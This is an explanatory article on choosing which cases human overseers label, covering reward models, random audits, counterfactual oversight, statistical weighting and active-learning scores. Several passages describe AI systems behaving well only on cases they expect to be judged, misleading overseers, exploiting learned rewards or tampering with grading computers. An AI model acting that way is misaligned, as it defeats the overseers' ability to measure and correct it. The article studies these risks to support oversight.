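# Choosing which cases a human overseer judges when labels are scarce

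## Many decisions and few human judgments

Human oversight of an AI system depends on people judging cases. A person looks at something the system did or might do and records whether it was acceptable, or which of two responses was better. Developers use these judgments to train the system and later to check it. But a widely used system makes far more decisions than anyone can read, so a person or program has to pick the few that people will see. Machine learning researchers have worked on a general version of this problem, called active learning, since the 1980s. In active learning, the learning program chooses which examples a human labels.

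An assistant might answer 100,000 requests a day while a team can judge only 100 of them. The team is the *overseer*, the person or group whose judgment defines acceptable behaviour. A *label* is the overseer's judgment on one case, which may be a rating, an approval or a choice between two options. The *labelling budget* is the number of labels, or the amount of expert time, available to the team, in this case 100 labels a day. If comparing two long answers takes three minutes, 100 labels take five hours of work and cover one request in a thousand. The ratio is harsher in *(An open theoretical question relevant to AI control.)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, with 100,000 questions a day and time for a human to answer exactly one.

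For image classification, developers can label a dataset once and train many models on it, but this breaks down when people have to evaluate a system's own outputs. Arbital's *Efficient feedback* explains that if the range of possible outputs is large, the judgments apply to the particular answers one system gives, and that system gives different answers after further training. A new model may also lead its users into different conversations. The overseer therefore needs fresh labels for each new model, and often several times during the training of a single one.

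### From comparisons to a reward model

An overseer who can give only a hundred labels cannot correct each of 100,000 answers. Developers therefore use the labels to train a *reward model*, which predicts how the overseer would judge the unlabelled answers. They then adjust the assistant's *policy*, its rule for choosing an action or response in a given situation, so that its responses earn higher predicted rewards.

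The usual label for this purpose is a *comparison*, which records which of two options the overseer prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces one from PRISM, a public dataset. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred the second answer. Choosing between two answers is often much easier for a person than writing an ideal one.

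The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects such choices to rewards. Write $r(x,a)$ for the reward of response $a$ to request $x$, a single number for how good the response is. The probability that the overseer prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}.$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The difference between two chess players' ratings predicts who wins in much the same way. To fit the reward model, the developer adjusts its parameters to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula.

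The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would leave each prediction unchanged. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons can therefore determine only relative rewards. Comparisons show which response is better but not whether either is acceptable, so an overseer who wants to separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones also has to approve some responses and disapprove others outright.

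The formula also treats people as more reliable than they are. It implies that the chance of a mistaken choice shrinks towards zero as one option gets much better than the other, but people make mistakes at some constant rate however easy the question. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from a person's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. To allow for this, they assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time, which with two options means a wrong answer about 5% of the time even on the easiest comparisons.

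### The labelling loop

With these parts in place, a day of oversight for the assistant goes roughly as follows.

1. The developer collects candidate cases, or builds them.
2. A program gives each candidate a *selection score*, the number by which it ranks candidates for labelling. The literature calls the rule that computes this number an acquisition function. Under random sampling this step drops out.
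3. The overseer labels the selected cases, up to the day's 100.
4. The developer refits the reward model on all the labels collected so far.
5. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses to which the reward model assigns higher rewards.
6. The cycle starts again with candidates from the changed assistant. It stops when the budget runs out or when the reward model predicts well enough on labels kept aside for testing.

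Without the fifth step, this is ordinary active learning, much as the lecture notes in MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* describe it for classifiers. The fifth step changes the problem because an assistant in training begins to give responses that nobody has judged, whereas training a spam filter doesn't change the stock of e-mail. Some of the assistant's new responses may earn high predicted rewards because the reward model is wrong about them. Christiano and colleagues ran the steps in parallel, sending new behaviour to the human, comparisons to the reward model, and updated rewards to the agent. They report that collecting comparisons during training improved performance and kept the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Their human raters compared clips covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours per task.

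A program needs a trained model to compute most selection scores, and it doesn't have one on the first pass through the loop. Developers can use part of the label budget on a random first batch. *From Selection to Generation* (Xia, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of active learning with large language models, describes another option, in which a language model labels or writes the first batch. Those labels can start the loop, but they are predictions of what a person would answer and contain no information from the overseer.

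### Where the candidates come from

The simplest source of candidates is the agent's own decisions. In a *random audit*, the overseer labels a random sample of them, chosen so that the agent cannot predict which ones a person will see. The sample supports a statistical guarantee about the decisions that nobody read, but it often misses rare events. *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers* (Lewis and Gale, 1994) gives the example of a class that contains 1 text in 1,000 and a teacher who has time to label 500. A random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no member of the class, which would leave the classifier no examples of it to learn from. The assistant's overseer has only 100 labels a day. A fault that affects 1 answer in 1,000 occurs about 100 times a day, but the day's random sample misses it 90% of the time.

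Lewis and Gale's remedy was to choose among existing texts. Their program applied the current classifier to every unlabelled text, picked those whose estimated probability of belonging to the class was closest to one half, passed them to the teacher, and retrained on the enlarged set. Choosing cases by how much the program is expected to learn from their labels is called *active selection*, and the stock of existing unlabelled cases is the *pool*. Cases can also arrive as a stream, with the program deciding about each one as it comes in. For the assistant, pool-based selection would mean ranking the whole day's log in the evening. Stream-based selection would mean deciding immediately whether to send each request to a person, which suits a system with little memory or processing power. The log used for a random audit can also serve as the pool, but active selection picks cases from it by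 score instead of by chance.

Building new cases, known as *query synthesis*, is the older idea. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) studied a learner that tries to identify an unknown set and can ask an instructor whether any item it chooses belongs. She called this a membership query. In her example, the set contains all pairs of poker hands in which the first hand beats the second. The learner might ask about a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, and the instructor would answer no. The learner can construct these hands itself instead of waiting for them to turn up in a game.

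In *Active Learning Literature Survey*, Settles (2009) distinguished query synthesis, selection from a stream and selection from a pool, and treated random sampling as the baseline for all three. Selection from a pool was by then by far the most common in applications. Lewis and Gale had already set query synthesis aside for text because they expected a human teacher to find machine-generated texts unintelligible. Language models have weakened that objection, and Xia and colleagues describe a shift from selecting examples in a fixed pool back to generating them on demand.

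### Why choosing can pay

The benefit of choosing which cases the overseer judges is clearest in one dimension. Suppose the assistant can grant refunds, and each refund is placed between 0 and 1 by size. The overseer approves every refund below some threshold and disapproves of every one above it. The assistant's developers do not know the threshold and want to locate it within an interval of width 0.001. If refunds are spread evenly over the range, this leaves 1 refund in 1,000 in doubt.

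The overseer could first judge $n$ refunds drawn at random. The threshold then lies somewhere in the gap between the largest approved refund and the smallest disapproved one. The part of the gap above the threshold is longer than $s$ only if all $n$ refunds miss the stretch of length $s$ just above the threshold, which happens with probability $(1-s)^n$. Summing these probabilities over all lengths $s$ gives an average length of $1/(n+1)$, apart from a negligible correction when the threshold is not very near 0 or 1. The part below the threshold has the same average length, so the expected width of the whole gap is about $2/(n+1)$. Reducing it to 0.001 takes about 2,000 labels, or 20 days of the overseer's budget.

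A program that chooses the cases first shows the overseer a refund at 0.5. If the overseer approves, the threshold is higher, and the program next shows a refund at 0.75. If the overseer disapproves, it next shows one at 0.25. Each answer halves the interval that contains the threshold, so after 10 answers the interval's width is $1/2^{10}$, or 1/1,024. Labels for ten random cases would have left an expected gap of 0.18.

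The advantage grows with the precision required. According to Settles, the number of labels needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$ with random labelling and to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ with halving. Each extra decimal place therefore takes ten times as many random labels, but only three or four more labels with halving. In a one-dimensional example in the MIT notes, about 6 chosen labels got as close to the boundary as nearly 100 random ones. This agrees with the formulas, which give widths of 0.016 for the chosen labels and 0.020 for the random ones.

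Halving requires the developer to be able to ask about any point, which is easy for refunds because a developer can write a request for any amount. A pool of existing cases is almost as good if it is dense enough. With 100,000 logged refunds sorted by size, 17 answers are enough to find the two neighbouring refunds where approval turns into disapproval, and the program can infer the other 99,983 labels. If the log contains few refunds near the threshold, the threshold can't be located more precisely until somebody writes a case that falls in the gap. Outside simple settings like this one, a case written for that purpose may be unrecognisable to the overseer.

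Repeatedly halving the interval also requires asking the questions one after another, because each depends on the last answer. This isn't possible if the overseer receives all 100 questions in the morning. Evenly spaced questions still cut the interval to 1/101 of its original length, and a second batch of 100 inside what remains cuts it to about 0.0001 of the original, so the loss from working in batches is tolerable here.

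Wrong answers do more damage, because halving never goes back and one mistake discards the half that contains the threshold. If each answer is wrong 5% of the time, the chance that all 10 are right is only 60%. Asking every question three times and taking the majority raises this to 93% and takes 30 labels, still far fewer than 2,000. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the questions are not equally hard. The last few concern refunds within a few thousandths of the threshold, where the same person might well answer differently on another day. This variation is called *label noise*. It remains however many labels people give, and it tends to be worst near the threshold, where halving asks its final questions.

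The remaining assumption is that the developers know the form of the rule, in this case a single threshold. Suppose the threshold is at 0.7 and the overseer also objects to a narrow band of refunds, 0.001 wide, around 0.3. The overseer approves the first case, at 0.5, so the search moves upwards and never tests anything lower, and the program marks the whole band as approved. Two thousand random labels would have hit that band at least once with a probability of 86%. When the rule can take any form, choosing cases may save no labels, and Angluin describes classes of rules in which each membership query eliminates at most one candidate. Settles notes that most theoretical results as of 2009 assumed both noiseless labels and a known class of rules. An overseer's idea of an acceptable answer satisfies neither condition, so the ratio of 2,000 labels to 10 is better read as the most that choosing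 could save in this example than as a forecast for a real assistant.

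## Judging a random sample of what the agent does

Labelling a random sample would probably have found the band of refunds that the halving search missed. A random sample can include any part of the agent's behaviour, and the method works whatever form the overseer's rule takes. But it is slow, and the rarer the fault, the longer it takes to find.

### Deciding first and drawing afterwards

Developers usually collect labels, train a system on them and then deploy it. The requests may change after deployment, which makes the old labels less relevant. The system may also have learned a pattern that held only in its training data, for instance that politely worded refund requests are the legitimate ones. Paul Christiano proposed a remedy that he calls counterfactual oversight. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains that the overseer labels a random subset of the decisions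 that the system makes in use, drawn after the system has made them. The developer keeps training the system on those labels.

The assistant first answers a request. A random number generator then selects that answer for judgment with probability 1 in 1,000. If the answer is selected, the overseer labels it and the developer trains on the label. The word "counterfactual" refers to the other 999 in 1,000 answers. Training pushes the assistant towards answers that the overseer would have rated highly if they had been selected.

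Write $S=1$ if the draw picks a case and $S=0$ if it does not. If the draw is independent of the request $x$ and the answer $a$, then

$$P(x,a \mid S=1) = P(x,a \mid S=0).$$

Every property of the answers, including the share of bad ones, therefore has the same expected frequency in judged and unjudged cases. An assistant that does well on the judged answers must also do well on the rest, apart from sampling luck. This no longer holds if the assistant can tell in advance which answers the overseer will judge, which could happen if the developer picks every thousandth request or if requests marked for review arrive with a slight delay. Training could then teach the assistant to be careful only on the answers that will be judged. Christiano doubts that researchers would ever need a cryptographically secure random number generator to prevent this. He wanted to check that a nearly watertight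 version exists and needs fairly few resources, which would make ordinary approximations less worrying.

The guarantee covers only averages over one period and one version of the assistant. If requests change suddenly, the assistant may handle them badly until new labels arrive. Random sampling also doesn't prevent harm by itself, because the overseer reads an answer only after it has gone out, and 99.9% of answers are never read. A label records only what the overseer thought of the answer. If an answer misleads the overseer, the label will be wrong, and random sampling doesn't correct it.

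### What random labels cannot distinguish

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, equated Christiano's scheme with Stuart Armstrong's proposal for safe oracles (systems that only answer questions). One danger with an oracle is that its prediction can make itself true. For example, customers who read a forecast of a bank run may withdraw their money and cause the run. To avoid this, the developer of a counterfactual oracle trains it only on randomly chosen episodes in which nobody reads its answer before the label exists.

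Wei Dai broke the design into supervised training, learning that never stops, and random selection of the training episodes. Supervised training requires labels that the oracle's output has not influenced, so the person preparing a label may see the question but not the oracle's answer. A random audit usually can't meet this condition unless the label is a correct answer that someone can produce independently. An overseer who approves or rejects the agent's own answer has to read it first, so this kind of audit doesn't protect against answers that influence their reader.

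The discussion under the post turned to whether independent labels are enough. Wei Dai had argued that an oracle could not cheat if a simple automatic calculation compared its answer with the label. Alex Turner objected that a physical computer does this calculation and the oracle might find a way to affect it. Christiano replied that the usual training method, gradient descent, does not favour such tampering. Gradient descent adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error. He said an oracle that tampered would escape further correction, but so would one that interfered with its training in any other way. He regarded this as a question of inner alignment, meaning whether the trained system pursues the objective it was trained on.

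Wei Dai then revised the original claim. One oracle might minimise the actual distance between its answer and the label, while another might minimise the number that the grading computer reports. They would behave identically in every episode without tampering, so labels from those episodes could not distinguish them. A random sample is representative of the cases that have occurred so far, but it cannot include a situation that has not yet arisen.

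A commenter called Ofer had a related worry about systems that sacrifice performance now to do better in later episodes. His example was a training procedure that scrambles the model after every failure and leaves it alone after every success. Over a long enough run, this would leave a model whose behaviour secures success in every future episode. He later agreed that the argument doesn't apply to gradient descent, and Christiano said that most commonly used algorithms roughly converge to optimising performance within a single episode. Evan Hubinger still thought training might produce a model that optimises for later episodes, because such models may be simpler to find. The thread didn't resolve this. Wei Dai also listed problems that random selection doesn't address, including a predictor that predicts a hostile party will take control of its labels and answers to suit that party.

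### How many labels a rare failure takes

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the agent's decisions is bad. The probability that $n$ random labels contain no bad decision is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ random labels without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$. At any higher failure rate, a sample of this size would have no failures less than 5% of the time. For the assistant, 100 labels without a failure give a bound of 3%, which could still mean 3,000 bad answers a day. A single failure in the sample raises the bound to about $4.7/n$.

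The developer can use the same equation to calculate how many labels it takes to see a failure of a given frequency. If a failure affects 1 answer in 10,000, the developer needs 29,956 labels for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. That takes about 300 days at 100 labels a day, and about 1,500 hours of work at three minutes a label. Over those 300 days the assistant would give 30 million answers, and about 3,000 of them would have the failure.

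These figures hold only if the overseer recognises every bad answer. If the overseer misses half of them, the bound doubles to $6/n$. When the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, an overseer who wrongly rejects even 1% of good answers will report far more failures than exist.

The developer can combine labels from many days only while the agent stays the same. Thirty days without a failure give 3,000 labels and a bound of 0.1%. If the developer retrains the agent every week, each version gets 700 labels, and its bound is 0.43%.

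Arbital considers the alternative of keeping a stock of human-written answers and scoring every new model against them. The answers can be reused indefinitely, but this method gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one. It also misses conversations that the system's own errors create, such as when users start explaining in detail what it got wrong. The essay calls the expense of fresh labels an especially important obstacle for counterfactual oversight. It argues for fresh labels based on how the systems work, but doesn't measure how quickly labels lose their value.

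Arbital notes that raters may need to become stricter as a system improves, which would mean continually adjusting absolute scores but not comparisons. An audit can't rely on comparisons alone, though, because they don't give a failure rate. A developer could check whether the overseer's standards have changed by mixing some old answers into each new batch and seeing whether the overseer still judges them the same way.

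### Correcting for how cases were chosen

Random sampling takes many labels to find rare failures. Sending the overseer suspicious cases instead finds more failures but distorts the estimate of how common they are. Suppose the assistant makes 10,000 decisions and a filter flags 100 of them. Among the flagged decisions 20 are bad, and among the other 9,900 about 0.1%, or 10, are bad. The true failure rate is 30 in 10,000, or 0.3%. If the overseer labels all 100 flagged decisions and a random 100 of the others, the 200 labels will contain about 20 bad decisions, so the raw failure rate among them will be about 10%.

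The developer can recover the true rate by dividing each result by the probability that the case was chosen. Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\ell_i}{\pi_i}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of decisions, $S$ is the set of labelled ones, $\pi_i$ is the probability of choosing decision $i$, and $\ell_i$ is 1 if the decision is bad and 0 otherwise. Every flagged decision was chosen with probability 1, so a bad one counts once. Each of the others had a probability of 100 in 9,900, so a bad one counts 99 times. The random 100 contain 0.1 bad decisions on average, so the estimate averages $(20 + 0.1\times 99)/10{,}000$, or about 0.3%.

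That is only an average. About 90% of the time the random 100 contain no bad decision and the estimate is 0.2%, and about 9% of the time they contain one and the estimate is 1.2%. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.31 percentage points, against 0.38 for 200 labels drawn at random from all 10,000 decisions, so in this example the filter improves precision about as much as 100 extra random labels would. It does little for the guarantee on the decisions it passed over. Even if all 100 decisions sampled from that group were good, the guarantee would still allow nearly 300 bad ones in the group.

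When a program picks cases one after another and never repeats a case, the weights need an adjustment for the shrinking pool. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived it. Suppose the pool started with $N$ cases, the budget is $M$ labels, and $k$ cases are still unlabelled when the program makes a pick. The result of that pick gets the weight

$$w = 1 + \frac{N-M}{k-1}\left(\frac{1}{kq} - 1\right),$$

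where $q$ is the probability with which the program picked that case at that step. Averaging the weighted results gives an unbiased estimate. If every remaining case is equally likely, $q$ is $1/k$ and all the weights equal 1, as they should. A case with a smaller chance than that gets a larger weight.

Every remaining case must have some chance of selection. A program that always picks the highest-scoring case breaks this condition, and weighting cannot correct for the cases it leaves out. In the example above, an overseer who labelled only flagged decisions would estimate a rate of 0.2% every time. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking a case uniformly at random with some small probability and following the score otherwise.

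When training a reward model, it may not be worth using weights to correct for active selection. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights helped when they fitted a straight line to actively chosen points, because unusual points had pulled the line away from most of the data. But when they trained an image classifier with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits, the weights made it slightly worse. They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. A flexible network fits its training examples too well, which makes its training error too low, while the hard cases picked by active selection push that error up. The weights remove the second bias, so it no longer offsets the first. The same may hold for reward models, which are usually large networks, although small image classifiers are weak evidence for that. When the labels are used for measurement, the developer should normally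 apply the weights, because no model is being fitted to the test labels and so there is no second bias to cancel the first.

### Measuring an agent with few labels

A developer can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by choosing cases for measurement and weighting them correctly. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues did this in *Active Testing* (2021) for models they had already trained. If a developer could pick each case with probability proportional to the model's true error on it, one weighted label would give the exact average error. Nobody knows these errors beforehand, so the researchers predicted them with a second model, called a surrogate. On two simpler image datasets, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for the same precision, and on a harder one about half as many.

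The cases most useful for training an agent can differ from those most useful for measuring its error rate. A selection score for training gives low priority to cases with a lot of label noise, because another label there teaches little. Those cases still contribute to the error rate. Kossen and colleagues found that a common score of this kind did worse than a simpler one that counted all uncertainty. They also found that, for a neural network trained to classify images on only 250 examples, choosing cases by the network's own uncertainty was worse than choosing at random, because the network was confident about some of its mistakes. A surrogate of a different type, a random forest, did best, although it took less computation to train. They gave every case a minimum probability of selection to keep the weights bounded.

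Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use predictions for the cases that nobody labels. Applied to the assistant, $f_i$ is the predicted judgment of decision $i$, $y_i$ is the overseer's actual judgment, and $\bar f$ is the average prediction over all $n$ decisions. With $S$ and $\pi_i$ as in the Horvitz–Thompson formula, the estimate of the average judgment is

$$\hat\theta = \bar f + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{y_i - f_i}{\pi_i}.$$

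The first term is calculated as if the predictions were correct, and the second uses the labelled cases to correct for their errors. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier, but it is still right on average. The noise is lowest when the probability of labelling, $\pi_i$, is proportional to the typical size of the prediction error on cases like decision $i$.

Zrnic and Candès used a survey of American adults after the 2020 election to estimate the share who approved of Joe Biden's political messaging. Their method, which combines predictions with choosing whom to ask, needed over 85% fewer answers than a random sample without predictions, but only about 25% fewer than a random sample with the same predictions. Roughly, if plain random sampling needs 1,000 answers, adding predictions reduces this to 200, and also choosing whom to ask reduces it to 150. Most of the reduction came from the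 predictions, which a developer can also add to a random audit. In a census example, choosing cases mattered more, and the method needed over 60% fewer labels than random sampling with predictions.

These savings depend on knowing where the predictions are weak. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) trained the predictor for the same survey on a small dataset. Active selection then gave less precise estimates than uniform sampling, because some people whose answers the model predicted badly had a tiny chance of selection and so a huge weight if selected. Their remedy moves the selection probabilities towards uniform by an amount that depends on how good the uncertainty estimates appear. With enough data, and if the developer can estimate the prediction errors consistently, the resulting estimates are no less precise than those from active or uniform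 sampling alone.

Results for language models are mixed. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to choose test cases for one ten times its size. Across four text-classification datasets, the error of the estimate was typically 32% lower than with random sampling. Active testing did badly in one setting, which they traced to many wrong labels in the dataset. A wrong label on a case that the small model had rated as easy looks like a large error and carries a large weight in the estimate. This is a concern for audits because human overseers also make mistakes.

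Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that, for models that write free text before giving an answer, adapted versions of this weighting did not beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. Grouping the questions worked better, saving 22.9% of the labels on average. In this method, a small model answers each question ten times, and a program sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning. The program then samples at random within each group, so no single case gets an extreme weight. All four benchmarks had answers that a program could check, so the saving is unknown for open-ended answers, which human overseers usually judge.

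Liu and colleagues divide the labels between groups by approximating Neyman allocation, a rule from survey statistics that gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of the labels inside it. For the 10,000 decisions, the product is $100 \times 0.4 = 40$ for the flagged group and about $9{,}900 \times 0.032 = 313$ for the rest. Of 200 labels, 23 should go to flagged decisions and 177 to the others, which lowers the standard deviation of the estimate from 0.31 to 0.25 percentage points. But 23 flagged labels will find, on average, only 4 or 5 of the 20 bad decisions in that group, so a developer who wants to fix those failures would label all 100 flagged decisions.

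An automatic rater can also take over some of the judging, and Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out how often to pay for the human. Let $c_g$ and $c_h$ be the costs of an automatic and a human rating, $V$ the variance of the human ratings, and $E$ the automatic rater's mean squared error. If the developer picks cases for human rating at random, the best share is

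$$p = \sqrt{\frac{c_g}{c_h}\cdot\frac{E}{V-E}}.$$

If an automatic rating costs a hundredth as much as a human one and $E$ is a fifth of $V$, people should rate 5% of the cases. If $E$ is close to $V$ or above it, the automatic rater doesn't help and people should rate everything. Keeping $E$ well below $V$ is hard when failures are rare. At a failure rate of 0.3%, $V$ is only 0.003, so a rater that gives yes-or-no verdicts doesn't help even if it is wrong only 1% of the time. Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that choosing which cases people rate is no better than having them rate a fixed random share if the automatic rater is equally unreliable on all cases.

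### Splitting the budget

| | Random audit | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measuring how often the agent fails, and noticing faults that nobody expected | Improving the reward model with few labels, or finding suspected failures |
| Guarantee | Judged and unjudged decisions have the same expected failure rate; $n$ clean labels give a 95% bound of about $3/n$ | None for unlabelled decisions, unless every case had a known chance of selection and the developer weights the results |
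| Blind spot | Failures much rarer than 1 in $n$ | Failures that get a low score, including the predictor's confident mistakes |
| Cost | About $3/p$ labels to bound the failure rate at $p$, again for each new version | Often fewer labels, but a score for every candidate, and sometimes worse results than random sampling |

A simple way to divide the labels is to decide first how many the audit needs. Suppose the developer keeps each version of the assistant for 30 days and wants to show a failure rate below 0.2%. This takes 1,500 random labels without a failure, or 50 a day, and leaves 50 a day for active selection. The random labels can also test the reward model, provided the developer keeps them out of its training data until the test is over. If failures turn up in the random half, the bound gets weaker, and the developer has to fix the assistant or accept a higher rate.

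The alternative is a single draw with mixed probabilities. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that active selection would give to case $x$, and the team has $b$ labels for $n$ cases, the mixed rule is

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(x) = (1-\tau)\,\pi(x) + \tau\,\frac{b}{n}.$$

Zrnic and Candès use $\tau = 0.5$ by default when they update the model as labels arrive. Each of the assistant's 100,000 answers then has at least a 1 in 2,000 chance of being judged, compared with 1 in 1,000 in a purely random audit. Weights are at most twice as large as in the random audit, so even a useless score can at most roughly double the variance of the estimate. All 100 labels count towards the failure rate, but the simple $3/n$ bound no longer applies.

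The developer can also tune $\tau$ from data, as Li and colleagues do, but their method minimises the error of an average and does not reward finding new kinds of failure. While the reward model is new, a mostly random sample shows where its predictions are wrong, and the developer can shift more of the budget to active selection as the predictions improve.

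## Scoring how much a human answer would teach

Once the developer has decided how many labels active selection gets, a program has to rank the candidate cases. It ranks them before the overseer has answered, so every selection score is a forecast of how much the answer would change the reward model. Researchers have proposed several scores, and some of them waste labels, as a small example shows.

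Suppose the developer has trained an *ensemble*, meaning several reward models fitted to the same labels, and is choosing which of two comparisons the overseer should judge. In the greeting pair, both answers grant the same refund, but one opens with "Hello" and the other with "Hi". Every model predicts a 50% chance that the overseer prefers the first. In the late-refund pair, a customer asks for a refund 35 days after buying something with a 30-day return period. One answer makes an exception and the other politely refuses. Half the models predict a 90% chance that the overseer prefers the exception, and the other half predict 10%.

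The average prediction is 50% for both pairs. But the overseer's choice between the greetings would be nearly random however many labels the team collected, whereas one or two labels would remove much of the uncertainty about what the overseer thinks of late refunds.

### Entropy, margins and committee votes

The oldest scores use only the average prediction. Write $p$ for the predicted probability that the overseer prefers the first answer. The entropy of the prediction, in bits, is

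$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The entropy of the model's prediction, in bits, is 1 at $p=0.5$, 0.47 at $p=0.9$ and 0 when the model is certain. The margin is the gap between the probabilities of the two outcomes, $|2p-1|$, and a program that uses it picks the comparison with the smallest margin. With only two outcomes, choosing by highest entropy or smallest margin gives the same ranking as Lewis and Gale's rule of choosing texts with a probability near one half.

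Both pairs have an entropy of 1 bit and a margin of 0, so neither score distinguishes them. If the log contains many near-identical answers, the program may use the whole day's label budget on pairs where the overseer's choice is close to random. Entropy is the sum of label noise and model uncertainty, and more labels can reduce only the model uncertainty.

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed a different approach, query by committee, in 1992. As Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) describe it in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, the program draws several models that fit the labels so far, has each one vote on the outcome, and picks the case with the most even vote. This uses the differences between models but ignores how confident each model is. Fitted models rarely agree exactly, so half of them might give the greeting pair 51% and half 49%, which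 would make the vote as even as it is for the late refund.

Houlsby and colleagues built an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. Entropy and committee votes both performed poorly on it. On many real datasets, entropy did as well as the score they proposed. They took this as a sign that those datasets contain little noise. Human judgments of open-ended answers contain a lot of noise, partly because people disagree with each other.

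One fix is to use the variance of the models' probabilities instead of their votes. The variance is 0.16 for the late-refund pair and only 0.0001 for the greeting pair, where the models gave 51% and 49%.

### Expected information gain

Houlsby and colleagues started from uncertainty about the model itself, which a label is supposed to reduce. On late refunds, the models form two camps, one giving a 90% chance that the overseer will prefer the exception and the other giving 10%. If every model in the ensemble is equally likely to be right, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which camp is right. If the overseer prefers the exception, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the first camp from 50% to 90%, because that answer was nine times as probable under its models. The remaining uncertainty is $h(0.9)$, or 0.47 bits, so the label removes 0.53 bits. The opposite answer would remove the same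 amount by raising the probability of the second camp to 90%. In the greeting pair, every model gives both answers the same chance, so neither answer would reduce the uncertainty.

Calculated like this, the score needs an update for each possible answer to each candidate, which means 200,000 updates for 100,000 comparisons. But the information that a label carries about the model equals the information that the model carries about the label. Houlsby and colleagues used this symmetry to write the score in terms of predictions alone. For $K$ models with predictions $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and average $\bar p$, it is

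$$\text{gain} = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k).$$

The program subtracts the average entropy of the individual predictions from the entropy of the average prediction. This gives $1-0.47=0.53$ bits for the late refund and $1-1=0$ for the greeting, as before. Houlsby and colleagues call the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

The formula also separates the two kinds of uncertainty. It subtracts the models' estimate of label noise, leaving model uncertainty. The late-refund pair has 0.47 bits of noise and 0.53 bits of model uncertainty, while the greeting pair's uncertainty is all noise. A second label on the late-refund pair would add only 0.21 bits of information, because the first label would already have shifted the odds between the camps. A program that fills a whole batch from one set of scores therefore overvalues near-duplicates.

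Information gain and variance often rank cases alike, but they differ when an outcome is rare. If half the models predict a 1% chance of disapproval and half predict 11%, the variance is the same as if they predicted 45% and 55%, but the information gain is about five times as large (0.037 bits compared with 0.007). This favours information gain for an overseer who worries about rare failures.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared information gain with entropy and ensemble disagreement on simulated control tasks. They used five ways of estimating uncertainty, and only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five.

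Information gain still depends on the models estimating the noise correctly. If every model wrongly gives either answer about late refunds a 50% chance, the gain is 0 and the overseer never sees the question. Houlsby and colleagues also report that it occasionally chose the first few cases poorly, possibly because the model overfitted, and they suggest picking those cases at random. The score also counts any information about the model, including information that will never affect a decision. Their paper gives a version that averages over parameters of no interest, but the developer has to specify which those are.

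### D-optimal design for comparisons

Statisticians who plan experiments use a related score, which measures how precisely the data determine a model's parameters. It applies most directly to a reward model in which a pretrained network turns a request $x$ and a response $a$ into a list of numbers, the features $\phi(x,a)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(x,a) = \eta^\top\phi(x,a)$. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, the list typically has 4,096 entries. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey of human feedback that fitting the weights $\eta$ under the Bradley–Terry model is then a logistic regression on the feature difference $z = \phi(x,a)-\phi(x,b)$.

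Each label adds $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to a running total $M$, called the Fisher information matrix. The outer product $zz^\top$ is a table of the products of every two entries of $z$, and it records which directions in feature space the comparison tests. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest, at 0.25, when the two answers are equally likely to win. D-optimal design picks the comparison that makes the determinant of $M$ as large as possible. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains the aim geometrically, since a larger determinant means a smaller confidence region around the estimated weights. The greedy version, which *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) describes, adds one comparison at a time, and a standard identity simplifies the calculation:

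$$\det\!\big(M + p(1-p)\,zz^\top\big) = \det(M)\,\big(1 + p(1-p)\,z^\top M^{-1}z\big).$$

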